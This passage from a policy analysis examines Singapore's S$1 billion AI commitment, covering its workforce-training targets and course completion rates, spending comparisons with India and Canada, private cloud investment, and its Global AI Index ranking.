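In May 2026, Tan (2026) announced in *SMS Tan Kiat How’s Opening Address at SCS Gala Dinner* that the government would train 40,000 tech workers, equal to nearly a fifth of the country's 222,000 tech professionals. EDB reported that the number also includes final-year students. One of the courses, AIxTech, teaches people to move from writing code to directing systems of AI agents. It starts with online modules that fit around a job, followed by a learning community led by experts.

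Tan's reason was that AI can now do much of the routine work on which junior engineers used to learn their trade. This is a good argument for retraining, but the retraining makes the 15,000 target harder to interpret. The strategy defines a practitioner as someone who creates and deploys AI systems, and an engineer who directs AI agents arguably does that. IMDA could close the gap of 9,000 by counting fewer than a quarter of the 40,000 as new practitioners. There is no sign that it plans to, but any future count will need an explanation of who is included.

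### Course places and jobs

The obvious objection to the broader goals is that the government can fill course places much more easily than it can put practitioners in jobs. Subsidised AI courses already reach this many people in a year. The Ministry of Education's *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026) reports that more than 105,000 people took up 137,000 places across about 1,600 courses in 2025.

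Far more people have enrolled in the accountants' programme than have finished it. The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants wants to train 60,000 people in three years, and more than 15,000 enrolled in the first two months. Media OutReach Newswire's *Singapore Advances Towards Building an AI Fluent Accountancy Profession* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 over 250 people (about 1.7% of those enrolled) had earned a digital badge and almost 80 (about 0.5%) had finished the full 30 hours of online learning. Two months is a short time for people with full-time jobs, so completion should rise. But Teo, speaking eight days before that announcement, measured the AI fluency programmes for tech and accountancy by the "over 10,000 professionals" they had reached. If officials count the 100,000 in the same way, they could meet the goal with very few people finishing a course.

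Some training goals also include people who are already trained. In September 2026, 23 financial institutions committed to train more than 80,000 employees in AI skills by 2028. Xinhua's *Singapore finance sector to train 80,000 staff in AI by 2028* (2026) reported that more than half of the institutions' employees had already received training. It is unclear whether any of these employees also count towards the 100,000.

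Courses can also become outdated quickly. The Star's *Singapore must train more people to build AI, top official says* (2026) includes a warning that programmes may be years out of date by the time their curriculum gets formal approval. AIxTech partly addresses this by regularly updating the AI tools its learners use.

Teo has acknowledged that defining success is difficult. In an interview in March 2026, she compared AI skills to a language and said the government still had to work out the "minimum vocabulary" that an accountant or a lawyer needs. She said the government would look at whether employment stays high and wages keep rising, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to monitor employment, wage growth as it rolls out AI programme*. Workers care most about these results, but they also depend on trade, interest rates and AI's effect on demand for labour, so wages could rise or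 fall regardless of how good the courses are.

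## How the commitment compares with other countries'

A simple ranking of governments' announced AI spending would be misleading. Some totals include only public money, while others add what companies say they will invest. The periods and definitions of AI also differ. In November 2024, Japan's government announced more than ¥10 trillion (about US$65 billion) by fiscal 2030, but this was for semiconductors as well as AI, and part of it was to be investments and loan guarantees, which the state may get back. Some governments also count money twice by including sums from earlier budgets in a new strategy.

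A fairer comparison counts only public money, divides it by the number of years it covers, and adjusts for population and GDP. Singapore's S$1 billion was worth US$743 million when Wong announced it, or about US$149 million a year for five years. That is roughly US$25 a year for each of the country's approximately 6 million residents, and about 0.027% of its 2024 GDP of about US$550 billion.

### Singapore, India and Canada

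India and Canada are useful comparisons because both have five-year plans that, like Singapore's, pay for compute, skills and industry.

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, three weeks after Wong's Budget statement. Its budget is Rs 10,371.92 crore (a crore is 10 million), or about US$1.25 billion at the March 2024 exchange rate. The Press Information Bureau's *Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024) first gave the rounded figure in its title, and the bureau repeated the exact sum in early 2026.

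Canada launched its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced targets for jobs and AI adoption but no spending total. The Canadian Franchise Association (2026) puts new spending at more than C$2.3 billion, or about US$1.6 billion. The largest item is C$700 million to subsidise computing for companies that build and run AI models. A further C$500 million will help businesses adopt AI, and the same amount will back promising start-ups.

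| Country | Public commitment | Total | Per year | Per person per year | Yearly share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Over S$1 billion, February 2024 | US$743 million | US$149 million | US$25 | 0.027% |
| India | Rs 10,372 crore, March 2024 | US$1.25 billion | US$250 million | US$0.17 | 0.006% |
| Canada | Over C$2.3 billion, June 2026 | US$1.6 billion | US$320 million | US$8 | 0.014% |

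The last two columns use rounded 2024 figures: 1.45 billion people and a GDP of US$3.9 trillion for India, and 41 million people and US$2.24 trillion for Canada. Canada's yearly sum assumes that the government will spend the money evenly over the strategy's five years.

Singapore's commitment is the smallest in total and per year, but the largest per person and as a share of GDP. It is about three times Canada's and more than 140 times India's per person, and about twice Canada's and four times India's as a share of GDP. The later S$1 billion for public AI research would roughly double Singapore's yearly sum while the two commitments overlap.

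*Examining Singapore's AI Progress*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, has a similar result for research alone. As a share of GDP, Singapore's government-supported spending on AI research and development was 18 times that of the United States. But the American economy is about 50 times as large, so the US government still spent nearly three times as much.

Whether to compare total spending or spending per person depends on what a government is buying. Total spending matters most for compute, because Nvidia does not charge small countries less for its chips. Spending per person is more informative for skills, since training more people costs more. Singapore's high spending per person therefore suggests that it can afford to train a large share of its workforce, but not that it can buy as many chips as Canada.

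### How firm the totals are

India publishes more than Singapore about what happened after the announcement, and its figures show that headline sums can be unreliable. According to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), the Mission spent only Rs 19.24 crore in 2024–25. The government then cut the 2025–26 budget from Rs 2,000 crore to Rs 800 crore, and budgeted Rs 1,000 crore for 2026–27. At the March 2024 exchange rate, Rs 1,000 crore is about US$120 million, less than Singapore's yearly average.

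Even if the Mission spends both budgets in full, it will have used about 18% of its money after three of its five years. Actual payments may be lower. The personal website veda.ng, citing a reply to India's parliament, reported that the agency running the Mission had received Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, or 3.9% of the total.

Although spending has been low, by August 2026 India's government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian AI models and approved subsidised compute for 237 projects, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The approved compute totalled 9.3 million GPU hours, equal to about 1,060 chips running continuously for a year.

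The Mission mostly subsidises access to chips that private cloud companies own, so it incurs many of its costs only when people use the chips. This also makes the number of chips a poor measure of results. The government advertised more than 38,000 GPUs, but veda.ng cites an Economic Times report that users were running only 7,418 of the 33,099 GPUs companies had committed.

Singapore has not published comparable spending figures, so the table compares what the three governments promised. If Singapore has also spent slowly, its actual yearly spending per person is lower than US$25.

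The main uncertainty about Canada's figure is how much of the money is new. CFA describes the whole C$2.3 billion as new, but Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* gives a total of more than C$2 billion and describes the measures as a mix of new and previously announced ones. Using the lower total would not change the countries' ranking.

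The strategy also mentions C$1.75 billion from Canada's 2025 budget to draw private investment into innovative companies, The Logic reported. Including that money would raise Canada's yearly spending to about 0.025% of GDP, almost level with Singapore's. But counting all of it would overstate Canada's AI spending, because the money is for innovative companies in general.

### Headlines made of private money

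The largest national AI figures consist mostly of money from companies and investors rather than government budgets. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest US$500 billion in American data centres over four years. The following month President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, mostly from companies and foreign investors. The European Commission then launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

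Singapore's S$1 billion is much smaller than these sums, but the proper comparison is with private investment in Singapore. The Singapore government reported in May 2026 that AWS was set to invest S$23.5 billion by 2028 and Microsoft S$7 billion by 2029, together about 30 times the government's commitment.

The AWS figure also includes S$11.5 billion that the company had already invested in Singapore by the end of 2023. The plan it announced in May 2024 added S$12 billion. Without the earlier investment, the two companies' plans total S$19 billion, or about US$2,300 per resident, compared with about US$1,600 for the French pledges and US$1,500 for Stargate. Singapore therefore also compares well on private investment per person.

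That comparison makes Singapore look somewhat better than it should. AWS and Microsoft will spend part of the money on ordinary cloud services, and their data centres in Singapore serve customers across the region, so a resident of Singapore doesn't necessarily get more computing power than a resident of France.

Private investment also outweighs public money in India. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) compares the two countries' investment to argue that private capital matters. The IndiaAI Mission's entire budget is about a twelfth of India's $15 billion.

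### Why the talent targets do not match

Singapore's target of 15,000 practitioners looks modest beside Canada's target of up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) puts the number of existing jobs "directly associated with AI" at 150,000, or about 3.6 per 1,000 people. Singapore had about one practitioner per 1,000 people in 2025 and would have 2.5 if it reached its target.

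Canada is not necessarily ahead, because the definitions differ. Jobs associated with AI could include sales staff and managers at AI companies, whom Singapore would not count as practitioners. The 250,000 figure is defined even more loosely, since the strategy describes these as jobs created "through the adoption of AI", which could include a nurse or a warehouse manager whose employer grew by using AI. The prime minister's announcement described the same 250,000 more narrowly, as "AI-related jobs".

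The IndiaAI Mission's skills programme aims to support more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students, or 13,500 in all. That total is close to Singapore's 15,000, but it covers students, some of whom will never work in AI, whereas Singapore's target covers working practitioners, including those who trained elsewhere. The Indian figure is best compared with the number of places in Singapore's own training programmes.

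### Third place in the Global AI Index

Officials in Singapore often cite the Global AI Index, a ranking that the British publisher Tortoise Media created and The Observer now publishes. Singapore came third in the 2025 edition, behind the United States and China and ahead of the United Kingdom and South Korea. That edition covers 93 countries and combines 108 indicators of talent, infrastructure, operating environment, research, development, government strategy and commercial activity, according to Taiwan News.

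Singapore ranked third in the 2024 edition, far behind China and just ahead of the United Kingdom. Raconteur reported scores of 100 for the United States, 54 for China, 32 for Singapore and 30 for the United Kingdom.

Singapore's small size also helps its ranking. The 2024 index gave about 75% of the weight to scale, meaning the total amount of AI activity, and 25% to intensity, which adjusts for population or the size of the economy. Singapore scored 100 for intensity, the highest of any country. If the overall score is the weighted sum of the two, intensity contributed 25 of Singapore's 32 points, and the country scored below 10 for scale. The ranking is therefore good evidence that Singapore has a lot of AI activity for its size, but weak evidence that the total is large.

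The S$1 billion cannot explain the rank either, because Singapore overtook the United Kingdom in 2023, before Wong announced the money. The commitment may have helped Singapore stay there, though partly just by being announced. The index's measure of government strategy covers planned spending on areas such as training and research infrastructure, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*. A government can therefore improve its score by announcing money, whether or not it has spent any.

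Other rankings give very different results. India came 17th in the 2025 Global AI Index but third in a Stanford University ranking. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford, notes that small countries such as Singapore do especially well when the indicators are adjusted for population. India does better without that adjustment.

### Is S$1 billion enough?

Wong said in his Budget statement, as reported by TechNode Global, that he wanted to "crowd in private sector resources along the way" rather than rely on the S$1 billion alone to build an AI industry. Josephine Teo has made a similar case in an interview on EDB's website, emphasising collaboration with companies and the use of AI at scale.

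The government argues that a small country can gain a great deal from AI without building the most advanced models. Tan See Leng, the minister in charge of energy and industry, defended this approach to Parliament in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Impact of global AI capital expenditure* (2026). He cited a government survey in which about three in ten firms had adopted AI, and about seven in ten of those reported that their workers had become more productive. He also said that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had set up research labs in Singapore, which bring skilled jobs without the government having to fund a leading lab of its own.

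In *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment*, Yu (2026) describes a move from pilot projects towards using AI across companies and whole sectors. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia links Singapore's preference for partnerships over self-sufficiency to its structural limits.

SEA-LION, AI Singapore's family of language models, is a good example of what modest sums can do. It came out of a S$70 million programme and a collaboration with companies including Google and Alibaba. By May 2026, organisations across the region had used it in over 60 deployments, and the Indonesian technology company GoTo had built its own model on it. Adapting other developers' models is far cheaper than training a leading model from scratch, but it depends on those developers continuing to share them.

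That dependence is central to the case against relying on a small public budget. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google in China, argued that AI tends towards monopoly because better products attract more users, whose data improves the products further. He expected the United States and China to get so far ahead that other countries would become their digital client states, according to Fortune (2024). Lee wrote before Singapore made its commitment and was discussing other countries in general, but if he is right, S$1 billion would do little to change the outcome. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports part of his argument, finding that a few countries still have most of the world's large-scale compute and advanced model development.

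Canada's government describes its organisations' reliance on foreign computing providers as a vulnerability and plans to build a large public supercomputer. Singapore has been more willing to rely on foreign cloud companies.

In an Indian government tender in May 2025, the lowest bid to rent out an Nvidia H100 chip on a monthly contract was Rs 134.10 an hour, or about US$1.57. At that price, Singapore's S$500 million for compute would rent about 5,400 chips around the clock for five years. Prices in Singapore would probably be higher.

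A few thousand chips would be plenty for adapting models such as SEA-LION, but not enough to compete with the leading AI companies, which train models at sites with hundreds of thousands of chips. A central pool of compute would be a sensible use of part of a budget this size. Chng (2024) suggested one just after the announcement, in *Singapore's new S$1 billion gambit to be a pre-eminent AI hub*. She wanted the government to fund it for start-ups, universities and research agencies to share, because chips were scarce and expensive.

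The S$1 billion is enough for a country that mainly wants to use AI, but far too little to build leading models independently. Singapore has chosen the cheaper goal, and its early results on adoption are good. Microsoft ranked it second in the world for the spread of AI use in 2025. It is much less clear that public money attracted the private investment, since AWS had put billions into Singapore before the commitment.

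The bigger risk is that Singapore controls neither the private investment its approach relies on nor, as the American licensing rule showed, the supply of chips. Tan warned Parliament that a fall in global AI investment could hurt Singapore's electronics, precision engineering and wholesale trade. If foreign technology companies cut back, the government's S$200 million a year would replace less than a tenth of what AWS alone plans to invest annually.
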